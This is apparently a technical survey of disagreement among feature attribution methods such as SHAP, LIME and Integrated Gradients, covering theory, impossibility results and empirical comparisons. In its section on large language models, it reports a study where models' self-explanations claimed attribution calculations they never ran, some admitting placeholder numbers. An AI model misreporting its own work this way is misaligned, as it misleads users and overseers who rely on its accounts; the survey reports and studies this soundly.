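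Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the reference input with the model $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) with the reference (0, 0), but (0, 1) with the reference (1, 0), because only $x_2$ then differs between the reference and the input. A reference of zero can also be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that the explanation of the same prediction can depend on how the data encode gender, since the encoding determines what zero means.

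An explainer can use several reference inputs at once. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed from each reference input separately. Averaging the reference inputs first gives the same result for linear models but not in general. For the model $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the references (0, 0) and (2, 2) give attributions of (½, ½) and (−1½, −1½), which average to (−½, −½). The average of the two references is (1, 1), the instance itself, so using it as the only reference gives (0, 0).

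Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagreed about the loan applicant because they use different paths from the reference to the instance. Integrated Gradients follows one straight line, while SHAP uses Shapley values, which average over paths that change one feature at a time.

Methods that alter the instance at random also need a perturbation distribution, which determines what the altered copies look like. Finally, the analyst must decide what counts as a feature. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the reference, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ encode one property and the analyst treats them as a single feature, that feature gets ½, whereas their separate values add up to ⅔.

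### Checking a disagreement before reporting it

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

1. Verify that both explain the same output and use the same units as features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks find no mismatch.

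By this standard, a conflict between plain gradients and KernelSHAP does not count, because the two compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey consider such conflicts the most common reported disagreements. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution.

Taken strictly, that principle means these choices fully determine an attribution, so two methods that match on all of them can differ only through approximation error or a bug. The four steps are less strict because they leave out the path. For the loan applicant, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values pass every step. They use the same output, features and reference, and neither has approximation error, but their attributions are (1, 0) and (½, ½). This disagreement is informative about the model because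 it comes from how income and savings interact.

Their reporting checklist has ten items. Authors should describe the model and the output explained, the features and any processing before display (such as dropping signs), and the reference input. They should then give the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling design, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the computing budget, along with random seeds and uncertainty. As evidence, they should report a test of whether the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

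### Explainers as local approximations

Han and colleagues give a more general account of why explainers differ. They show that eight methods all approximate the model $f$ near the instance $x_0$ with a simple model $g$, chosen to minimise an expected loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of linear models, $\xi$ is the random change to the instance, and its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ compares either the outputs of the two models or their slopes.

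| Explainer | How the instance changes | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Added Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Added Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a LIME variant | Added Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by one factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Slopes |
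| LIME | Features switched off, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

DeepLIFT and several methods for image networks do not fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from it. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the worst-case loss of the best simple model over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its maximum loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. It is therefore futile to look for the best explainer without first specifying the neighbourhood.

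If $f$ is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero, so the theorem rules nothing out and cannot explain the conflict over $3a + 0.5b$. Han and colleagues attribute that conflict to the loss. Methods such as Integrated Gradients and LIME give $g$ the scaling factors or on-off switches instead of the altered instance, so the weights of $g$ incorporate the feature values. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's own weights. That is sound advice for someone who wants the weights, but the contributions 0.3 and 2 are also correct.

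Their experiments show that the choice of neighbourhood can determine which explainers perform best. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 predictions. They then altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best.

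### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what a user can infer about a model from one attribution, and it would hold even if only one explainer existed. Surveys often paraphrase it loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, and that disagreement is therefore mathematically unavoidable.

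Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues left conditional SHAP to future work.

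Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond this neighbourhood, and the reference distribution gives positive probability to the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with any two-piece linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

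The user applies some decision rule to the attribution. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with one behaviour, of correctly accepting that behaviour. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the alternative behaviour, of correctly detecting the alternative. The conclusion is that for every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

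A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let $x = 1$ with a reference of 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs increase by 1 between the reference and the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But near $x = 1$, a small increase in $x$ raises A's output and lowers B's. The proof generalises this construction to show that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both.

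This is a worst case over models, so it does not imply that SHAP misleads about every model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could identify which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

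A Shapley value can be near zero because a feature has no effect or because its effects cancel out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials that took such values to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They suggest querying the model directly at many nearby points instead. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations can detect sensitivity with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms.

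*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends these negative results to more explainers. It calls an explanation informative if knowing it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction, measured by how well those models can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and neither is SHAP about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative under restrictions, such as limits on the function's slope and curvature for gradients or on tree depth for SHAP. Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation reveals about the model as a whole, so their results are consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that a gradient can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

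*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a different result with a similar name, proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. The proof relies on the existence of models that predict about equally well but use the features differently.

### Interactions, dependence and regions of agreement

If two methods are complete and linear and use the same reference distribution, any difference between their exact attributions is a sign that the model has interactions. In a model without interactions, each feature has its own function $f_j$, so both methods must give it the attribution $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$.

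*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and distinguishes three ways to treat interactions. A pure effect is what a feature adds when no other feature is known, a full effect is what it adds when all the others are known, and a Shapley value is a partial effect that lies between the two. For the loan applicant, income has a pure effect of 0, a Shapley value of ½ and a full effect of 1. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two explanations differ only in how they treat interactions, the gap between them for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve that feature.

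Their other source of disagreement is dependence between features. If two explanations differ only because one uses conditional and the other marginal distributions, the gap is itself an attribution of

$$\delta(x, S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(w - 1)\,f(x_S, X_{-S})\bigr],$$

where the expectation uses the marginal distribution of the unknown features $X_{-S}$ and $w$ is their conditional density divided by their marginal density. Independent features have $w = 1$, so the gap disappears.

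Their toy model is $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and $X_4$ tends to follow $X_3$. The pure effect of $X_1$ is 0, because positive and negative values of $X_2$ cancel out, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, both effects are $3x_1$. Likewise, the marginal and conditional effects of $X_4$ differ over the whole dataset but agree once $X_3$ is fixed.

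GRANITE searches for such regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries splitting the data on each feature, recomputes both explanations using only the data on each side, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. Limits on depth and region size, followed by pruning, keep the number of regions small. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the tree split the data by time of day and by whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single average curve for the hour of day described neither pattern well.

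Across three types of model and four pairs of explanation methods, one split left 21 to 42 per cent of the original disagreement on test data, and three levels of splits left 2 to 16 per cent. The comparisons covered effect curves and global importance scores, so these figures do not show how much splitting would reduce disagreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients. Herbinger and colleagues warn that smoothly varying effects may need many regions.

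Restricting the reference data to a region brings the methods into agreement, but it also changes the quantity each one computes. Comparing a day with other working days is often more useful than comparing it with all days, but it is a different comparison. Their claim that disagreement comes only from interactions and dependence applies within their framework, which does not include plain gradients. For example, the model $3a + 0.5b$ has no interactions, yet its two rankings conflict even if $a$ and $b$ are independent.

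### One label for different quantities

Disagreement that comes from different definitions can still harm users, because they rarely see the definitions. They receive a bar chart labelled "feature importance", whether the bars are slopes, contributions or Shapley values. A rejected applicant who asks which factor mattered most has not chosen a value function. If one correct method ranks income first and another ranks savings first, the applicant gets different advice depending on which package the lender installed.

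The label "important" can mislead even when the methods agree. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other popular methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose $x_1$ is the target plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ uses $x_2$ to predict the target perfectly. But if the target is a disease, a doctor who reads "important" as "related to the disease" would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is related to it.

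A valid comparison either matches the methods' settings or states that the methods measure different quantities. In a matched comparison, every method explains the same output using the same features and reference data, with enough computation to make sampling noise negligible. For example, Integrated Gradients averaged over 100 reference applicants can be compared with interventional SHAP on the same 100. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, so the remaining differences come from how they divide interactions among features. Plain gradients have no reference to match, so a study that includes them should state that it is comparing slopes from the gradients with contributions from the other methods.

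A default design runs each package with its default settings, as its users do, so it measures the disagreements they are likely to see. The study needs to record software versions and default values, because its conclusions apply only to those packages with those settings. If Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zeros and SHAP uses a sample of the training data, their disagreement may come from the different baselines rather than the formulas. Repeating the comparison with matched settings on the same models and instances shows how much of the disagreement disappears.

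## How much do explainers disagree about one and the same model?

Krishna and colleagues (preprint 2022; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024) measured disagreement on tables, text and images. They used ten trained models of six types and the same six explainers throughout: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The number of explainer pairs that can be compared varies because some explainers do not run on some models and some score different units.

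| Data | Models | Instances explained | Pairs of explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,482 defendants | 15 on each of the first two models, 1 on each tree model |
| German Credit, 20 features | The same four types | 200 applicants | The same |
| AG News, about 44 words per text | LSTM, a network that reads word by word | 7,600 news texts | 15 |
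| PASCAL VOC photographs | ResNet-18, an image network | 1,449 photographs | 1 on image regions, 6 on pixels |

### Tabular data

The study first reported negative rank correlations for 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers on the COMPAS neural network, and its revised version reported them for 14. In both versions, most pairs had negative correlations for some defendants, but these may still be rare, because a pair is counted even if its correlation is negative for only a handful of the 1,482 defendants.

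On average, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but any pair that took one method from each of these groups disagreed. This pattern held across models, metrics and values of $k$. It is expected from the methods' definitions, because the first two methods return slopes and the last two return contributions. If LIME and KernelSHAP also count as contributions, as they do in Han and colleagues' analysis, 8 of the 15 pairs compare a slope with a contribution. But this difference can't explain all the disagreement, because only one of the 15 pairs had no negative correlations, so at least six of the seven pairs of the same type had some.

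Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement "non-trivial" when the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other five metrics is below 0.75. A single cut-off for five metrics is hard to defend. At $k = 5$, two explanations that differ only in the order of their top two features have a rank agreement of 0.6, which counts as non-trivial disagreement, while random rankings of the seven COMPAS features average 0.71 on feature agreement, just below the cut-off.

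A more reliable result is that rank agreement on COMPAS fell as $k$ grew. Chance cannot explain this, because random rankings have the same expected rank agreement at every $k$. The explainers therefore matched more often at the top of the list than further down, which is somewhat reassuring for a reader who looks only at the first feature or two.

### Do more features or more complex models cause disagreement?

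Krishna and colleagues suggest two causes of disagreement. More features allow more possible rankings, so explainers are less likely to produce the same one. A simple approximation also fits a more complex model less well, and each explainer may go wrong in its own way.

The evidence that explainers disagree more when a model has more features is the lower rank agreement on German Credit, but part of that difference is due to chance, even though the comparison covers equal percentages of each dataset's features. The networks also differ in accuracy. The COMPAS network classified 84 per cent of test cases correctly and the German Credit network 70 per cent. Since 700 of the 1,000 applicants in German Credit are good risks, a rule that approved everyone would do about as well as that network. Explainers might disagree about it because it fitted noise rather than because it had twenty inputs.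 A better test would train models on nested subsets of one dataset's columns and correct every score for chance.

Explainers disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this, since complete and linear methods with the same reference data can only differ where a model has interactions. But the type of model is a poor guide to whether the function it has learned contains interactions. On COMPAS the network and the regression were equally accurate, and on German Credit the regression was more accurate, at 74 per cent against 70. The COMPAS network may well have learned a nearly linear function. Measuring the interactions in each fitted model would show whether disagreement rises with them.

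The proposed mechanism is also doubtful because it depends on each prediction having one true explanation, which gets harder to find as models grow. The loan applicant's prediction had two exact explanations, (½, ½) and (1, 0).

### Text

On the news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement in over 90 per cent of the top features, but this overstates the disagreement because two explainers can choose the same words and rank them differently. Two random rankings of 44 words would match at only about 2 per cent of positions.

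Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient times input reached 0.61. Two random choices of 11 words out of 44 would average 0.25, so the agreement corrected for chance is 0.48. On tabular data, however, the same two methods disagreed strongly.

Rank correlation was also low, and it is easier to interpret because its chance level is zero. LIME's average rank correlation with the other explainers was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. Both methods used 500 altered copies of each text. Krishna and colleagues had checked that using more copies changed the attributions little, but small changes can still reorder words with similar scores. Sampling noise may therefore explain part of KernelSHAP's lower figure. Running KernelSHAP twice on the same texts would show how much its rankings vary between runs.

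Earlier work on text came out of a dispute about attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much each word feeds into the model's internal representation of a text. People often display these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace had argued that attention is not explanation, partly because its ranking of words correlated weakly with the rankings from two simple attribution methods. That comparison supports their claim only if attribution methods are a fixed standard, which requires them to agree with one another. *Order in the Court* (2021), a workshop paper, found that they disagreed in most cases.

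In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, the same group (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reported the comparison at greater length. They trained a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network, and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on two datasets of film reviews and three of sentence or question pairs. Transformers are the design behind today's large language models. They trained each model with three seeds and explained 500 test instances per dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP called Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

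For DistilBERT, Kendall's τ between LIME and the other four attribution methods ranged from 0.003 to 0.29, depending on the method and dataset. Between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, τ averaged 0.11, so the two methods ordered about 56 per cent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent for random rankings. Agreement was much higher where one method builds on the other. Between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, τ was 0.39 to 0.55, and between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP it was 0.60 on question pairs. Between attention and the five attribution methods, τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, so attention's agreement with other methods was about as low as LIME's.

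Agreement was substantially higher on the BiLSTM. This fits the idea that complex models produce more disagreement, but the comparison included only one network of each kind. The gap could equally have another cause, such as how DeepLIFT propagates differences through each architecture.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other explainers. This follows from their results, because if those explainers hardly correlate with each other, a weak correlation with them is no evidence against a new method. They propose instead asking people whether an explanation matches human intuition for the use at hand, but this would test whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

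Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) replied that rank correlation is at fault, and that Pearson's correlation, which uses the attribution values themselves, measures agreement better. Suppose two explainers score a ten-word sentence. Both give the same two words 0.5 and 0.4, and both give the other eight tiny values, from 0.001 to 0.008, but in opposite orders. Of the 45 word pairs, 28 are reversed, so Kendall's τ is (17 − 28)/45 = −0.24, while Pearson's correlation is above 0.999. Pearson's correlation is the better description for somebody who wants to know which words mattered. Its weakness is that one or two large values can determine it almost alone.

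However, the choice of coefficient does not seem to explain Neely and colleagues' findings, because they also found similar results with Pearson's and Spearman's correlations.

### Image regions and pixels

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed more closely on photographs than on tables or text, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. They scored regions taken from PASCAL VOC's object outlines, which usually divide a photograph into only a few parts. With so few features, the top-$k$ scores would be high even by chance. The rank correlation would not be high by chance, but a few large regions may still make the explainers' task easy, since the region containing the main object will often have the most influence on the prediction.

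On pixels, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Some of this disagreement comes from their definitions, since Integrated Gradients returns contributions and SmoothGrad returns slopes. But Krishna and colleagues describe similarly strong disagreement between other pairs of gradient methods on pixels, so matching definitions may not be enough to produce agreement there. Such disagreement would not be surprising between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Averaging changes little when a model is smooth, as a small tabular network may be, but it changes a lot when the slope fluctuates from one pixel value to the next.

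Summing each gradient method's pixel scores within the same regions would show how much of the gap between 0.90 and 0.001 comes from the difference in units and how much from the explainers.

### Network traffic

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* provides more recent evidence from four tabular datasets of network traffic and three types of attack classifier. The correlation of −0.137 between LIME and SHAP comes from one neural network on one of those datasets, NSL-KDD. It is close to the zero expected from unrelated rankings, and far from the 0.90 that LIME and KernelSHAP reached on photographs.

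The study's broader averages range from 0.256 to 0.309, depending on the dataset. They mix differences between models with differences between explainers, so they do not measure how much explainers disagree about a single model.

It focuses on a problem that most comparisons ignore. Explainers query the model on artificial inputs, and in network data many of these are impossible, such as a record of non-TCP traffic with TCP-only flags. A model's output on such records is more or less arbitrary, and each explainer uses different ones. The protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT replace each method's usual neighbourhood, background data or reference with ones that follow the protocol rules to varying degrees.

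Averaged over the four datasets, the mean rank correlation was 0.366 among the protocol-aware configurations and 0.217 among the standard ones. This suggests that impossible inputs cause some disagreement, but the protocol-aware configurations changed both the sampling and the references. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, for instance, both switched from a reference of zeros to one from the training data. On one dataset, their protocol-aware versions correlated at 0.971.

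Greater agreement between explainers did not make them more repeatable. In six of twelve combinations of model and dataset, standard LIME returned exactly the same top features on every rerun. In those six, the average overlap between reruns of protocol-aware LIME was 0.575. This comparison is a little unfair to protocol-aware LIME, since cases that start at the maximum can only stay there or fall, but that selection alone could not easily produce a drop this large.

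### Large language models

Researchers can also ask a large language model to explain its own decisions. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared such self-explanations with post-hoc explainers on ten datasets. The task was to decide whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They used Llama 3.1-8B, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Three of the datasets were newly made so that the models could not have been trained on them.

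Each model answered yes or no and, in the same reply, gave every feature a score. The prompt defined what a score should mean but did not specify how to compute it. Of the post-hoc methods, LEMON is a variant of LIME. CERTA copies values from other records into one record in the pair until the answer flips, then scores each feature by how often a flip depended on it.

Self-explanations changed with the wording of the request. Teofili and colleagues compared a bare instruction, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with ten worked examples. Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The prompt is part of the model's input, so changing it may change how the model reaches its answer as well as how it explains it. The rankings are therefore not strictly explanations of one fixed computation.

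To compare the two kinds of explanation, they deleted the features that each one ranked highest and tracked how quickly the model's F1 score fell. A faithful ranking should make the score fall steeply, which gives a small area under the curve. The area was below 0.1 for the post-hoc methods and between 0.13 and 0.32 for self-explanations. Identical rankings would have produced identical areas, so the self-explanations must have ranked features differently from LEMON and CERTA, but the areas do not measure how much the rankings overlapped. The test also suits LEMON, which computes its scores by masking or replacing features.

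Self-explanations conflicted even within a single reply. Along with the scores, each model proposed a change to the records that should reverse its answer. At the word level, the changed words were rarely among those with the highest scores, and the average overlap was at most 0.05 for every model and prompt.

Teofili and colleagues prompted the models to explain how they had arrived at their scores, collecting 20 replies from each. Claude's replies consistently described a rule of thumb, in which conflicting fields get positive scores and matching fields negative ones, and stated that it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5's replies mostly claimed a full LIME calculation, with formulas, though several admitted that the numbers were placeholders. Llama's replies named different methods for different records. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm. A self-explanation is therefore closer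 to another prediction, about which features look important, than to a measurement of the model.

The units of comparison mattered here too. Teofili and colleagues ran CERTA once on whole fields, such as a product's title, and once on single words, then averaged the word scores within each field. The two rankings of fields had an average τ of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. This test isolates the effect of the units better than the one on photographs, where the explainer changed as well.

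Post-hoc explainers need many queries per prediction, which takes a lot of compute with a large language model. Teofili and colleagues' method, ELLMER, restricts the post-hoc explainer to features that the self-explanations often ranked highly. It scored nearly as well as the full methods with a fraction of the compute. The self-explanations were therefore good enough to narrow the search, although their rankings were unreliable.

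### Counterfactual explanations

Explainers that propose changes to the input can disagree completely and all be right. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 5, and an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 3. One explainer proposes raising income by 1 and another proposes raising savings by 1. The proposals have no feature in common, but anyone can confirm that each one works by querying the model again.

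Brughmans, Melis and Martens examined conflicts between counterfactual explanations over many datasets in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations: how transparency can be misleading* (2024). A lender with several valid counterfactuals to choose from, for example, can show an applicant the one that leaves out an awkward feature, such as age, without saying anything false.

Validity, the share of proposed changes that reverse the prediction, therefore cannot determine which counterfactual to show, but it can reveal false ones, which leave the prediction unchanged. When Teofili and colleagues applied the models' own proposals to whole fields, 63 to 81 per cent reversed the prediction, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for post-hoc and hybrid methods. CERTA always scored 100 per cent because it stops only once the prediction has flipped.

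### The same pairs in different studies

Setting the results side by side shows how little the names of two explainers reveal about their likely agreement.

| Pair | Model and data | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and a version of SHAP | ResNet-18, image regions | 0.90 (Spearman) | Krishna and colleagues |
| LIME and a version of SHAP | DistilBERT, text | 0.01 to 0.24 (Kendall) | Neely and colleagues |
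| LIME and SHAP | Neural network, network traffic | −0.14 (rank correlation) | *Protocol-Aware Auditing* |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT, text | 0.05 to 0.22 (Kendall) | Neely and colleagues |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with a shared reference rule | Neural network, network traffic | Above 0.91 on three datasets (Spearman) | *Protocol-Aware Auditing* |

Kendall's τ is usually somewhat lower than Spearman's coefficient on the same rankings, but not by nearly enough to explain these gaps. A shared reference can't fully explain them either, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT still disagreed when Neely and colleagues used the same padding token, a meaningless filler word, as the reference for both. The two studies also differ in the kind of network, the number of features and the plausibility of the reference, any of which could matter.

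Methods agree most dependably when one builds on the other, as with DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. Methods that measure slopes differ reliably from those that measure contributions on tabular data, but not on other kinds of data. On images and text, the level of disagreement depends on the unit being scored, so a figure for pixels or words should not be used for regions or fields.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

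Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to compare five pairs of explanations each for the COMPAS network. Participants said that the two explanations completely agreed in 4 per cent of responses, mostly agreed in 28 per cent, mostly disagreed in 50 per cent and completely disagreed in 18 per cent.

These percentages cannot be used to estimate how often explainers conflict, because the researchers picked the examples. They also describe their selection inconsistently. In the revised version, they report choosing examples with high disagreement. In the preprint, they report choosing a range of disagreement levels, but the appendix describes using the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of explainers. Participants therefore saw some of the worst conflicts or some of the mildest, depending on which description is right.

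When participants saw a conflict, they answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of responses instead of picking a side. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the conflicts that involved it and gradient times input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Among those who preferred Integrated Gradients, 86 per cent of the reasons were essentially that it had the better paper. Such reasons would be the same for any model and any defendant, so they cannot show which explanation describes a particular prediction correctly.

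Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their daily work, 14 had noticed explainers disagreeing, and three of the other five had not really paid attention to this. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules to resolve conflicts, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or the package with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve them, and the remaining two said they would use a separate measure, such as a faithfulness score, to decide between the explanations. Krishna and colleagues' preprint reports the first two groups together as 86 per cent, which is 12 people, recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning.

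## How much do explanations change with the model and the random seed?

A neural network gave one applicant in the German Credit data a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues explained this prediction five times with KernelSHAP, changing only the explainer's random choices. No two runs had the same top three features. One ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

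Two runs of KernelSHAP on this applicant can give completely different top features. If a researcher ran LIME and KernelSHAP once each and their top features differed just as much, the difference might come from the random seed rather than the methods. A difference between two methods is evidence about the methods only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs of each one.

For squared Euclidean distance there is an exact correction. Let $A$ and $A'$ be two independent runs of one explainer, and $B$ and $B'$ two independent runs of another whose attributions are on the same scale. Then

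$$\|\mathbb{E}A - \mathbb{E}B\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|A-B\|^2 - \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}\|A-A'\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|B-B'\|^2\bigr).$$

The left side is the squared distance that would remain if each explainer's output were averaged over enough runs to remove its noise. If the average squared distance is 0.010 between the two explainers, 0.006 between runs of the first and 0.004 between runs of the second, half of the apparent disagreement is noise. Top-$k$ overlap has no such formula, but a study can still report the overlap between explainers next to the overlap between reruns of each.

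The German Credit applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, the same three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. Some explainers have no sampling noise. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ten runs of TreeSHAP on the same input returned identical values.

### Varying one seed at a time

The dual-seed protocol of Hwang and colleagues varies the training seed and the explainer seed separately. For KernelSHAP, the explainer seed fixes which rows of the training data fill in the unknown features, and these rows are the background sample. The protocol has four steps:

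1. Fix the dataset, the training and test data, the model family and the explainer's settings.
2. Train the model under five training seeds and explain the same test instances each time with the same explainer seed.
3. Take one trained model and run the explainer on it under five explainer seeds.
4. For each instance, measure the distance between all ten pairs of explanations from step 2, do the same for step 3, and compare the two sets of distances.

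They applied it to four tabular datasets and five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a standard neural network and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. Each background sample had 100 rows. The last column of the table shows how often two explainer runs on the same FT-Transformer differed in their top three features.

| Dataset | People | Features | Usually the larger source | Top three differed |
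|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Model | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Model | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |

Retraining the model generally affected explanations more than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets, with exceptions for some models, while rerunning the explainer had the larger effect on the two large datasets. Hwang and colleagues plot this comparison but don't give a single number for the size of the gap.

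A likely reason is that the seed can greatly change a model trained on 313 people but has less effect on one trained on 36,000. The explainer draws 100 rows regardless of dataset size. ACS Income is consistent with this, since the FT-Transformer's top three changed less often there than on any other dataset. The explainer was not unusually noisy on ACS Income, so retraining must have changed the explanations very little.

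This result depends on using 100 background rows. When KernelSHAP covers every subset of features, its attributions are averages over the background rows, so their noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of differing top-three feature lists from 49 to 19 per cent. Differences between retrained models do not shrink in this way, so with enough background rows the model could become the larger source of disagreement on this dataset too.

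The noise on Give Me Some Credit also affected the top-ranked feature, which differed between two runs on the same FT-Transformer 42.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent on German Credit and 5.9 per cent on Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small attributions lie close together, so a little noise can reorder them.

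Replacing the random rows with a summary of the training data can reduce the noise. K-means clustering does this by grouping similar rows and using one typical row per group. It made reruns far more consistent, but on a decision tree for Give Me Some Credit, 89 per cent of the resulting top threes differed from those computed with the full training data, compared with 6 per cent for random rows. This is because the clustered background defines a slightly different quantity from the full training data.

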